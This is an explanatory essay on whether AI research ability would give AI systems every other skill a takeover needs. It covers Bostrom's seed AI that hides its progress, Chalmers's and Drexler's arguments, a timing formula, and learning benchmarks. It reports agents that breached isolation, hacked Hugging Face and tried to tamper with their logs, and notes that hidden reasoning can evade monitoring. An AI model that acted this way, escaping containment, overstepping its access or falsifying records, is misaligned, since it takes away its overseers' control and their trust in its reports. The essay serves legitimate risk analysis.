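# AI research ability as a master capability in AI takeover scenarios

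## What is a takeover decomposition, and what is AI research ability?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Nobody has data on one, so people who study the risk work from scenarios, which describe how AI systems could go from their present position to taking over. A takeover decomposition breaks a scenario into subtasks, such as hacking into networks, winning people over, planning months ahead or obtaining weapons, and names the ability that each subtask requires. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up an influential early list of such abilities in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI research ability differs from the others on these lists because an AI could in principle use it to acquire them. If it could do so quickly, tracking each of the others may not be worth the effort.

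### Why people break a takeover into parts

A decomposition gives companies and governments a list of capabilities to test AI models for. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), a paper with authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and nine other institutions, argued that developers need to identify a model's dangerous capabilities to make responsible decisions about training, releasing and securing it. It named nine: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself outside its developer's control). Most leading developers now test new models for such abilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and some companies' policies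 call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level. Experts still disagree about which combination of abilities, at what level, would be enough for AI systems to escape human control.

A skill belongs in a takeover decomposition because of its role in the scenario. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Playing perfect chess weakens no such constraint, but the ability to rent servers under a false name might, since an AI that wanted to survive a shutdown would need somewhere to run.

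Decompositions also help with forecasting. If a scenario requires hacking, persuasion and long-range planning together, it becomes feasible only when AI has all three, so a forecaster can focus on the ability that is furthest behind and what is holding it back. Decompositions help with debate too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports proponents' argument that spelling out the steps forces critics to say which one they find implausible. Skeptics answer that a scenario can be implausible as a whole even if each step is plausible.

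TakeOverBench, a website that the campaign group PauseAI and the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory launched in January 2026, is a working example of a takeover decomposition. It matches the capabilities from Shevlane and colleagues to public benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and links the capabilities to four takeover scenarios. It lists seven capabilities as required for a takeover with weapons of mass destruction, six for a takeover by persuasion, three for collusion among AIs that already hold powerful positions (planning, situational awareness and political strategy), and one for takeover by self-improvement (AI development).

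TakeOverBench's scores need careful handling, as its makers admit. Otto (2026) explained in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* that a score of 100% would not mean a takeover, because nobody knows the level of ability at which one becomes possible. The marks can also be arbitrary. At launch, 100% on the planning scale stood for tasks that take a human expert eight hours and that a model completes half the time. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, objected that METR's working lower bound for a takeover was 40 hours, then softened that to an initial guess at a warning threshold. Within a week the site had moved its mark to 40 hours. Some scores were also out of date. On TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page, the self-proliferation score came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was 13 months old. The page had no test for deception.

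The scenario with a single entry matters more here. An AI that could only improve AI would not control anything. TakeOverBench's summary of the scenario, *AI takes over by self-improving*, describes repeated self-improvement that leads to capabilities for autonomy, resource acquisition and influence. The other abilities are therefore still part of the scenario, but as results of self-improvement instead of requirements for it. On that account, self-improvement is more a way to reach any of the other three scenarios than a fourth alternative to them, and listing the four in parallel hides this.

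### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

Long lists of requirements make takeover look unlikely. If a scenario needs five steps and each has an 80% chance, multiplying the probabilities gives about 33%. Even at 90% per step, the total is only 59%.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, examined a calculation of this kind in a reply to a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The reviewer, who disagreed, split the path to catastrophe into five stages and estimated humanity's chance of escape at each: 10% that nobody ever builds such systems, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe enough, 70% that better methods work if ordinary training does not, 60% that people notice a near miss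 and shut the systems down, and 20% that the AI could not win anyway. The chance that humanity escapes at none of these stages is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

Yudkowsky's *Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes how multiplying the probabilities of many stages can make an outcome look too unlikely. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because Trump had to pass six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%. Yudkowsky argues that each probability must assume all the earlier stages have happened, but people rarely update enough on that assumption. They also overlook other routes to the outcome and tend to pick middling probabilities, so listing enough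 stages can make almost anything look improbable.

The revision matters most when the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 70% chance that some underlying ability arrives. If it does, each of five steps has a 98% chance; if it does not, each has a 38% chance. Any one step still has an 80% chance, because 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.38 comes to 0.80. But the chance of all five is now 0.7 × 0.98⁵ + 0.3 × 0.38⁵, or about 64%, nearly double the 33% that plain multiplication gives. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the underlying ability arrives, and each success is evidence that it has. Once the first step has happened, the chance of the second rises from 80% to 89%, and by the time four have happened the chance of the fifth is 97%.

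If AI research ability drives the other abilities in this way, a forecaster who estimates the probabilities of hacking, persuasion and weapons skills separately and multiplies them will underestimate the chance of a takeover. This correction applies only to steps that depend on what AI systems can do. Three of the reviewer's five stages concern whether training gives AI systems safe goals and whether people react in time. A surge in AI research would not settle either question in favor of a takeover, though it might leave people less time to react. Harms concedes that reasoning in stages is sometimes sound. People also often make the opposite mistake of finding a detailed story convincing and forgetting that every detail has to be true.

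### What AI research consists of

The AI systems in question are mostly large language models, networks of billions of adjustable numbers that learn from text. Work on them starts with an idea, such as a change to the network's design, a better way to pick training data or a new kind of practice task. Someone writes code to test the idea and runs the experiment, usually on a small model first. The researcher then uses the result to decide what to try next. Daniel Paleka's *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) breaks the daily work down further: turning instructions of varying detail into code, running experiments and fixing small faults in them, checking for bugs, spotting anomalies in the data, and alerting people when a run goes wrong.

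AI experiments need specialized chips, and a company has a limited number of them, which it also needs for training its main models and serving its customers. AI research therefore differs from fields like pure mathematics, where a faster thinker can get more done just by thinking. Once writing code takes little effort, access to chips may limit how fast research can go, which is known as a compute bottleneck.

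Ideas that survive go into the training of a full-size model, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next piece of an enormous body of text. Its average error is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text, and says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

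In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. At this stage the model learns to solve science problems, write working code and act as a helpful assistant. A low pretraining loss therefore does not guarantee skill at any particular job. That skill also depends heavily on which tasks the developer chose to score and whether they can be scored well. Code often can be, because a program passes or fails its tests, while a persuasive speech or a wise research plan is far harder to score.

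The last step is evaluation, in which researchers test the finished model on problems it has not seen, including tests for dangerous capabilities. The results shape their next round of ideas. Evaluation takes judgment because a model can do well on a test for reasons unrelated to the skill the test is meant to measure.

### Writing code, running experiments, choosing problems

AI research includes writing code, running experiments that someone else has specified, and choosing what to work on. Models are much better at some of these tasks than at others, which explains much of the disagreement about whether AI can "do AI research".

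Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Claude has also become very good at running experiments toward a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open-ended test, Claude agents worked on an unsolved problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model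 can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. But people still picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

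Choosing what to work on is the hard part. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Paleka thinks models lag here because nobody quite knows how to train for it. Evidence that an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after the idea, so it makes a poor reward for reinforcement learning. Anthropic has tried to measure progress using 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path. It showed its models only what came before, and another copy of Claude judged whether the model or the human proposed the better next step. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favors the models because it includes only moments when the human chose badly, and choosing a good next step is a narrower skill than choosing a good project.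 The trend is therefore more informative than the win rate. Anthropic itself says large gaps remain in choosing goals.

Definitions of "AI research" vary in scope. *AI 2027* forecast a "superhuman coder", which its *Timelines Forecast* defines to include implementing experiments but not coming up with ideas or ranking them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the same group, has an Automated Coder that can replace a project's entire coding staff, and a later Superhuman AI Researcher that matches the best human's research taste and makes all human researchers obsolete. It has a separate milestone for AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive work, and the group describes its conversion from research skill to general skill as very rough. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not distinguish coding from taste.

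Measurements vary just as much. TakeOverBench defines AI development broadly enough to include building new AI systems from scratch, but it tests this with MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competition problems whose goals and scoring are already set. Anthropic publishes a figure for the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that this share was about 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and that Claude did no part of the work with full autonomy. To produce the figure, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks into 542 categories and had Claude rate how far each was automated. The figure is useful for tracking change over time, but AI could lead a large share of a company's tasks while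 the company still depended on a few people to decide which tasks are worth doing.

AI research ability in the full sense is skill at all of this work, including ideas, code, experiments, training data and judging the results. According to the master-capability claim, AI systems that have this ability soon gain every other ability a takeover requires. Is that claim true, and if it is even partly true, which capabilities are still worth tracking?

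## Why would AI research ability make the other subtasks beside the point?

The argument that one ability could lead to the others is about sixty years old and has changed over time. Its usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected such a machine by 2000. People would then never need to invent anything else, he wrote, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

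None of this shows that AI research ability supplies other abilities, because Good's machine is better than people at everything from the start. The master-capability claim starts from a weaker AI, one that is excellent at AI research but may be mediocre at persuading people or planning a campaign. Later writers therefore had to add a further step, that such an AI could use its research skill to gain the other skills a takeover requires.

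### How the other abilities entered the argument

The philosopher David Chalmers added the step in *The Singularity* (2010) while trying to avoid the word "intelligence", since critics doubt that any single quantity deserves the name. He replaced it with two kinds of capacity, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it is at least proportionally better at creating systems with even more of it. H is a capacity that people care about, and it need not amplify itself. His example of G is programming ability, a large part of AI research. The capacities he thinks people care about include the abilities to do science, create weapons and take over the world.

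G grows by compounding. Suppose people can build a system with 1.1 times their own G, that system can build one with at least 1.1 times its own G, and so on. After n generations, G is at least 1.1ⁿ times the human level, which is more than 100 times by the 49th generation.

H rises only if G "tracks" it. The argument needs only what Chalmers calls loose tracking, which means that some level of G is high enough to guarantee any given level of H. In one of his illustrations, a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G. If G grows 10% per generation, it rises a hundredfold by the 49th generation, but H does so only by the 73rd. If H needed a millionfold rise in G, it would take 145 generations. Loose tracking guarantees that a skill arrives eventually but sets no limit on the wait, and the master-capability claim requires the skill to arrive soon.

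Chalmers calls the extent of the correlation between G and H a "substantive open question", and he points out that abilities that correlate in humans may not correlate in artificial systems. But he also offers an easier condition, in which G only has to correlate with the ability to create systems that have H. For example, good designers may be no happier than anyone else, yet they might be good at designing happy systems. Similarly, an AI researcher need not be persuasive to build a persuasive system. Chalmers suspects that enough capacities will correlate with G in one of these two ways to make an explosion interesting.

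Bostrom's *Superintelligence* applied this idea to takeover. Chapter 6 lists six tasks that would matter to an AI seeking control. Intelligence amplification covers AI programming and related research, which a system can use to raise its own intelligence. Strategizing is planning for distant goals against intelligent opponents. Social manipulation could recruit human helpers or persuade an AI's keepers to let it out. Hacking could yield computing power, money and control of infrastructure. Technology research could yield weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity would bring wealth to buy influence. Bostrom calls sufficient excellence at any of these a "superpower". He writes that an AI with the intelligence amplification superpower could use it "to acquire any of the other intellectual superpowers that it does not possess".

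In Bostrom's takeover scenario, AI research comes first. Scientists build a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence. Once it is better at AI design than its programmers, it improves itself rapidly, developing the other five superpowers along the way. It then prepares in secret before acting openly. Bostrom expects the seed AI to be strong in mathematics and programming but weak with people. He warns against assuming that the mature system would have the same weaknesses, since it could give itself any abilities it lacked, including "empathy" and "political acumen".

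Bostrom's wording is narrower than the master-capability claim. The word "intellectual" leaves out physical production, which he handles separately. He thinks one compliant human accomplice would probably be enough for the AI to start building machines of its own. An AI also has the superpower only if its skill at amplifying intelligence substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so at most one system can have it at a time. An AI that could replace every researcher at one company would not qualify if rival companies had similar systems. The AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher needs only to make human researchers obsolete. Anyone who applies Bostrom's conclusion to a timeline starting at that milestone has to add the time it takes to get from there to his threshold.

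Bostrom also found it unclear whether a system could have some of the superpowers but be unable to get the rest for a significant time. He thought an AI that was a brilliant strategist might reach superintelligence by steering human AI researchers, for instance, so in his account intelligence amplification is not the only ability that could lead to the others.

### Does the AI that does the research gain the skills?

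In Bostrom's scenario, one system does the research, gains the skills and uses them. The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) disputes this in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He agrees that automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and calls it the "most direct path" to one, but he sees no natural role in it for an AI agent that rewrites itself.

His reason is that AI development divides into loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires an AI that is good at everything. Combining them in a single self-directed agent would make the job harder without improving the results. He thinks automated research might well produce such an agent, but does not need one to run.

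Drexler claims at least as much as Bostrom about the range of skills that AI research could supply. He equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. By that definition, a collection of AI tools that can build a translator, an aircraft designer or a military strategist on request is generally intelligent, even if no program in it has all of those skills. He calls the products services and expects their range to become practically complete.

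He disagrees with Bostrom about who ends up with the skill. AI developers routinely run training code that produces a persuasive model without making the code itself any more persuasive. People can easily overlook this difference between producing a skill and having it, because a person who learns to persuade becomes persuasive. An AI researcher that wanted to take over the world would therefore gain nothing merely by producing a persuasive model. It would also have to get hold of that model and direct it.

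This is a good objection to Bostrom's picture of a lone system improving itself, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Drexler notes that AI systems can pass on what they know by download, so any program with access to the file containing a skill could copy it. He also concedes that AI services could help people develop dangerous agents and empower bad actors. AI companies now use general-purpose models for a large part of their research, so the AI that runs the experiments may already be quite good at other things.

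There is also recent evidence that AI systems do not always stay within the tasks they are given. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, describes an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face for private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This was very far from a takeover, but the agents lacked the docility that Drexler thought would be deeply ingrained in AI development systems by default.

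### The argument in four premises

Put together, these texts give an argument with four premises:

1. AI research ability can raise any skill that a takeover needs to the level needed, either in the AI that does the research or in a system that it builds.
2. It does so sooner than the skill would otherwise come.
3. It does so before people can respond.
4. The AI that does the research can use the result.

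If all four hold, people worried about a takeover can watch for AI research ability and stop tracking the other subtasks. No author here defends all four in this form, though Bostrom comes closest.

Bostrom and Drexler both hold that AI research can supply any skill (premise 1), Bostrom for intellectual abilities and Drexler for an open-ended range of services. Chalmers thinks this is plausible for many capacities and leaves the rest open. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, saying that after an intelligence explosion AI could quickly overtake human experts in most domains. AI might therefore still lag in a domain that some takeover scenario depends on. They explain that AI research suits reinforcement learning because an AI can make a change, run a test and see whether it helped, whereas biology may depend more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier and more expensive. The section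 "Would better AI research produce every skill a takeover needs?" covers the doubts about transfer.

These writers all describe an explosion, but they differ on its timing (premise 2). When Chalmers writes that greater-than-human AI would lead to superintelligence "soon after", he means within decades, although he thinks years would be a reasonable guess. Chan and colleagues mean years of progress squeezed into months or less. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on growth assumptions they have not adequately supported. The section "How quickly could automated AI research raise AI capabilities?" covers the speed of the loop.

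The timing premise is only a comparison of two dates, however, so whether it holds depends on the skill as well as on the speed of the loop. A fairly slow loop could satisfy it for a skill that would otherwise be thirty years away, but no loop, no matter how fast, can bring forward a skill that AI already has.

Premise 3, that the skills arrive before people can respond, depends on people as much as on AI. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI hides its progress to avoid raising alarm. Chan and colleagues raise a similar worry that doesn't require a secretive AI. They point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure.

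However, defenders in mostly digital fields, such as cybersecurity, might keep pace with attackers, and automated researchers could also work on safety. Drexler thinks that human guidance need not slow down basic AI research, so people could have both speed and control. Chalmers expects that if anything stops an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be a lack of motivation, because people might decide not to build such systems or the systems might decline to build successors. Governments and companies can do more to make this premise false than any of the other three.

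Premise 4 concerns who gets to use the result. Bostrom's self-improving system uses its own new abilities, while Drexler denies that the research system needs to have the new abilities itself. Chalmers's chain falls between the two, because each system builds a separate successor and the dangerous skill appears in an AI that did not do the research. That successor might share its maker's aims, since Chalmers thinks a system's values may well constrain the values of the systems it creates. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that AI systems with bad goals could "poison" the development of later ones.

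A takeover does not require the AI that did the research to gain the other skills itself. The argument needs only the weaker premise that some AI that people do not control ends up with them. But an AI could be the best researcher in the world without this being true, because people might still control every AI that has the skills.

### Working out a date

The argument implies a formula for timing, though none of these authors puts it this way. Each skill in a takeover scenario has two possible dates. The first, its arrival date, is when AI would reach the level the scenario needs if nobody automated AI research. The second is the date AI research is automated plus the skill's conversion lag, the time automated researchers take to bring the skill up to that level. AI has the skill at the earlier of the two dates, and the scenario becomes feasible once AI has all the skills.

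In symbols, if aᵢ is the arrival date of skill i, cᵢ is its conversion lag and R is the date when AI research becomes automated, the scenario becomes feasible at

T = maxᵢ min(aᵢ, R + cᵢ)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a scenario needs hacking, persuasion, planning and physical production, which AI would develop in 6, 30, 36 and 60 months without automated AI research. AI research becomes automated in month 18.

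| Skill | Arrives on its own | Conversion lag | Arrives through automated research | Earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 6 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| Persuasion | 30 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Planning | 36 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Physical production | 60 | 24 | 42 | 42 |

The scenario becomes feasible in month 42, when physical production arrives. Without automated research, it would take until month 60. If every lag were 3 months, the scenario would become feasible in month 21 whichever of the last three skills it required, because all three would arrive at once.

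The table also shows which forecasts affect the answer. If a forecaster is badly wrong about persuasion, and it would have taken 300 months to arrive on its own, the answer is still 42. The same error about planning wouldn't change the answer either. But if automation comes a month earlier or later than expected, or if the lag for physical production is a month shorter or longer, the answer moves by a month. Because R is a common cause of the steps, forecasters also can't simply multiply the steps' probabilities.

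Physical production has the longest lag in the example because automated AI research works on software, and factories take time to build. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ajeya Cotra, who has led AI safety grantmaking for the funder Open Philanthropy, said she expects AI to beat the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. She thinks it could then take AI another year or two to control enough machinery to make more of itself, including the chip factories, the repairs and the supply of raw materials, though she is very uncertain about how hard this would be. AI may automate AI research some time before it beats experts at all remote work, in which case the lag between automated research and physical production would be longer than one or two years. Chan and colleagues add that even a generally superhuman AI might have to wait for experiments,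 for supply chains in specialized materials and for regulators.

How much this matters depends on what the scenario includes. If Bostrom is right that an AI could get by with a human accomplice, physical production may not belong on the list. Without it, the example scenario becomes feasible in month 24, compared with month 36 without automated research. Requiring the AI to have its own factories adds 18 months here, more than any plausible correction to the date for persuasion or planning. So even someone who accepts that AI research ability drives everything else still has to consider which subtasks the scenario requires.

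The list of skills can be ignored only if all the conversion lags are short. Suppose at least one skill, like physical production in the example, would arrive on its own only after every conversion lag had ended. The scenario's date must then fall between R plus the shortest lag and R plus the longest. If the lags range from 2 to 4 months, that window is so narrow that the list of skills hardly matters. If they range from 2 to 24 months, the window is nearly two years wide, and only the details of the scenario can narrow it.

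The formula covers only the first two premises. It gives the date when AI systems have the skills, but it does not show whether people will respond in time or whether an AI that people do not control will end up with the skills. It also gives a rough measure of how long people have to respond. In the example, they have 24 months from when AI research is automated to when the scenario becomes feasible. If every lag is 3 months, they have 3 months.

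### A strong and a weak version

On the strong version of the master-capability claim, only the date when AI research becomes automated matters, because every other skill follows almost immediately. On the weak version, AI research ability is the most important of several abilities, and a forecaster also has to know about the slow ones. With the lags in the table, the example supports the weak version. Automation brings the scenario forward by 18 months, but in month 18 a feasible takeover is still two years away.

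The weak version can also be false. If AI research were automated in month 36 or later, automated researchers could not deliver physical production before month 60, and it would arrive by then without them. AI research ability would then make no difference to the date. The same would be true if AI already had every other skill in the scenario before it could do AI research.

*Superintelligence* is close to the strong version for an AI that clears Bostrom's very high bar. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is also close to it. The post describes AI research ability as an amplifier because a system that has it can fix its own shortcomings. It warns that once this ability reaches a dangerous level, many other dangerous abilities might appear suddenly. Drexler comes near the strong version on skills but rejects the conclusion about takeover.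 Chan and colleagues fit the weak version best. They expect an intelligence explosion to make many dangers arrive sooner, but add that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as cybersecurity or mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

The LessWrong post also responds to the hope that AI research ability will come late. A delay would give persuasion and the other skills longer to develop by themselves, so fewer would be missing when it arrived. The formula gives the same result. If automation came in month 34 of the example instead of month 18, AI would already be able to hack and persuade, and planning would be two months away. But this is a reason to keep tracking those skills, because someone who watched only AI research would learn about the hacking ability 28 months late.

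## Could a general ability to learn, or some other skill, play the same role?

A second form of the master-capability claim holds that the ability to watch for, because it supplies all the others, is general learning ability rather than AI research. An AI with this ability could learn new skills in any field quickly and from little experience, as a capable person does in a new job. It could learn persuasion directly, for example, without first building a better AI.

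In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet formally defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, which he separates from skill itself. Developers can produce skill at any single task by building in enough knowledge of it or supplying unlimited practice, so a program can play one game extremely well and be unable to learn another. In Chollet's view, the intelligence lies in the process that produced the program, not in the program itself.

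He would score a system by averaging over a range of tasks. Leaving aside a weight for how much people value each task, a task contributes roughly

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that a learner could not get from its starting state plus the simplest program that would have done perfectly during practice. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it takes in while practicing, measured on the same scale. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.1 and the second needs 0.7, they score 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1) = 2 and 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.67. The first is three times as intelligent by this measure, although both reach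 the same skill.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, because they depend on the shortest possible program for each task. In practice, Chollet would give people and machines the same tasks, assume the same starting knowledge, and compare how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. The starting knowledge should be what he thinks people are born with, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

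Chollet also argues that every learning ability is limited in scope. He compares it to physical fitness, which lets a person take up many sports but not survive on Venus. People likewise learn some kinds of task well and others badly, and an AI that learns puzzles efficiently may not learn persuasion efficiently.

### Learning during use and building a successor

An AI agent consists of a model, whose adjustable numbers are called its weights, and a stored state outside the model, such as notes, saved programs and records of past work. The CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, describes learning as an update to either or both:

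(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s the stored state, e the latest experience and U the rule for updating. An agent that only writes notes changes s but not θ. An agent that trains itself as it works also changes θ, a little at a time. Automated AI researchers would train a new model, replacing θ entirely.

An agent's notes take effect at its next step. They require no chips beyond those already running the model, and no access to the weights or training code. Training a leading model from scratch takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips, which an AI would have to be given access to or obtain some other way.

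Developers also have an obvious time to test a new model, between the end of training and release, which they lack when a model keeps learning. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a released model continue to learn is "loss of certification" rather than computing time, because every benchmark report and security review applies to one specific set of weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a safe model could drift into unsafe behavior if malicious users feed it bad data or new training accidentally erases its safety training. For now, most models keep their weights fixed after release, largely because training on new tasks tends to make a model worse at old ones. An agent's notes leave the tested weights unchanged but can still change what the agent is able to do, and developers will only find out if they read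 the notes or test the agent again.

General learning ability adds a term to the formula for when a takeover scenario becomes feasible. If the ability arrives at date G and an AI then needs time lᵢ to learn skill i, AI has that skill at the earliest of aᵢ, R + cᵢ and G + lᵢ. In the earlier invented example, AI research became automated in month 18, and persuasion and planning followed in month 24. If a fast learner appeared in month 12 and needed two months to learn both, AI would have them in month 14, and someone watching only AI research would miss their arrival. The same AI might also learn AI research in those two months. Automated researchers could then start on physical production in month 14 and finish in month 38 instead of 42. Automated researchers might also be the ones who build the fast learner.

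### How well AI learns within a task

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes tests based on his definition. In the first two editions, the test taker sees a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The third edition is a collection of small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has at most seven kinds of move, and isn't told the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished it.

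The number of moves serves as a proxy for experience. A player's score on a level is the human baseline divided by the player's number of moves, squared, with a cap for players who beat the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many moves scores 1%. Later levels, which combine what the player learned earlier, count for more.

When the foundation released the test, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize lists 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and 99.95% for OpenAI's GPT-6 on September 2. By late November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, and the best models from Google and Anthropic were above 97%. Smaller models are still far behind, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% when tested in October.

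ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures come from a controlled study of 458 people, described in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. The best run on the 55 games reserved for testing commercial models cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game. That is much more than the $13 or so a game that ARC Prize paid its human testers, but tiny compared with the cost of training a new model.

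Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry only its own written notes from one move to the next, but reached 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read. This suggests that outsiders could not inspect much of what Astra learned during a game, so learning during use may be hard to monitor even when an AI keeps notes.

OpenAI could have raised this score through practice, in Chollet's sense. The foundation suspects that developers raised their scores on the first two editions this way, by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' own numbering for colors while solving one, although the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the test. For the third edition, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. Memorization is therefore a poor explanation for a score near 100%, but practice on large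 numbers of invented games could still have helped, and outsiders cannot easily check how much of that practice a model has had.

The more serious limit is the test's scope. ARC Prize says Astra's result is not proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and respond the same way every time. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly argues that the whole approach risks measuring aptitude at one class of puzzle. A person an AI is trying to persuade may respond differently each time, and the AI may not find out for weeks whether it succeeded. Still, the games test the kind of learning that the second form of the claim requires, and AI went from scoring almost nothing on them to outperforming the typical person in about half a year.

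### How well AI keeps what it learns

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a single game. To acquire the range of skills a takeover needs, an AI would also have to keep what it learned and apply it to new problems, which researchers call continual learning.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tested how well AI agents learn from experience in six fields, including software engineering and disease forecasting. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, and the labels change halfway through. The researchers ran each agent once with its history and once with a fresh start on every question, then measured how much of the possible improvement the history delivered. The best agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, achieved about 25% of that improvement. It kept its whole history in context and did better than agents with special memory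 systems. Agents often held on to early beliefs even after feedback showed they were wrong.

Experience mainly makes AI research agents faster. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents a series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents scored 24 points higher on a 100-point scale when they kept their history than when they started afresh. By the deadline the gap was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with their history. Most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, but all five agents did better early on with their history.

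Results on professional work are similar. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. These figures reflect existing ability as well as learning, since an agent that fails the second level of a task cannot attempt the three after it.

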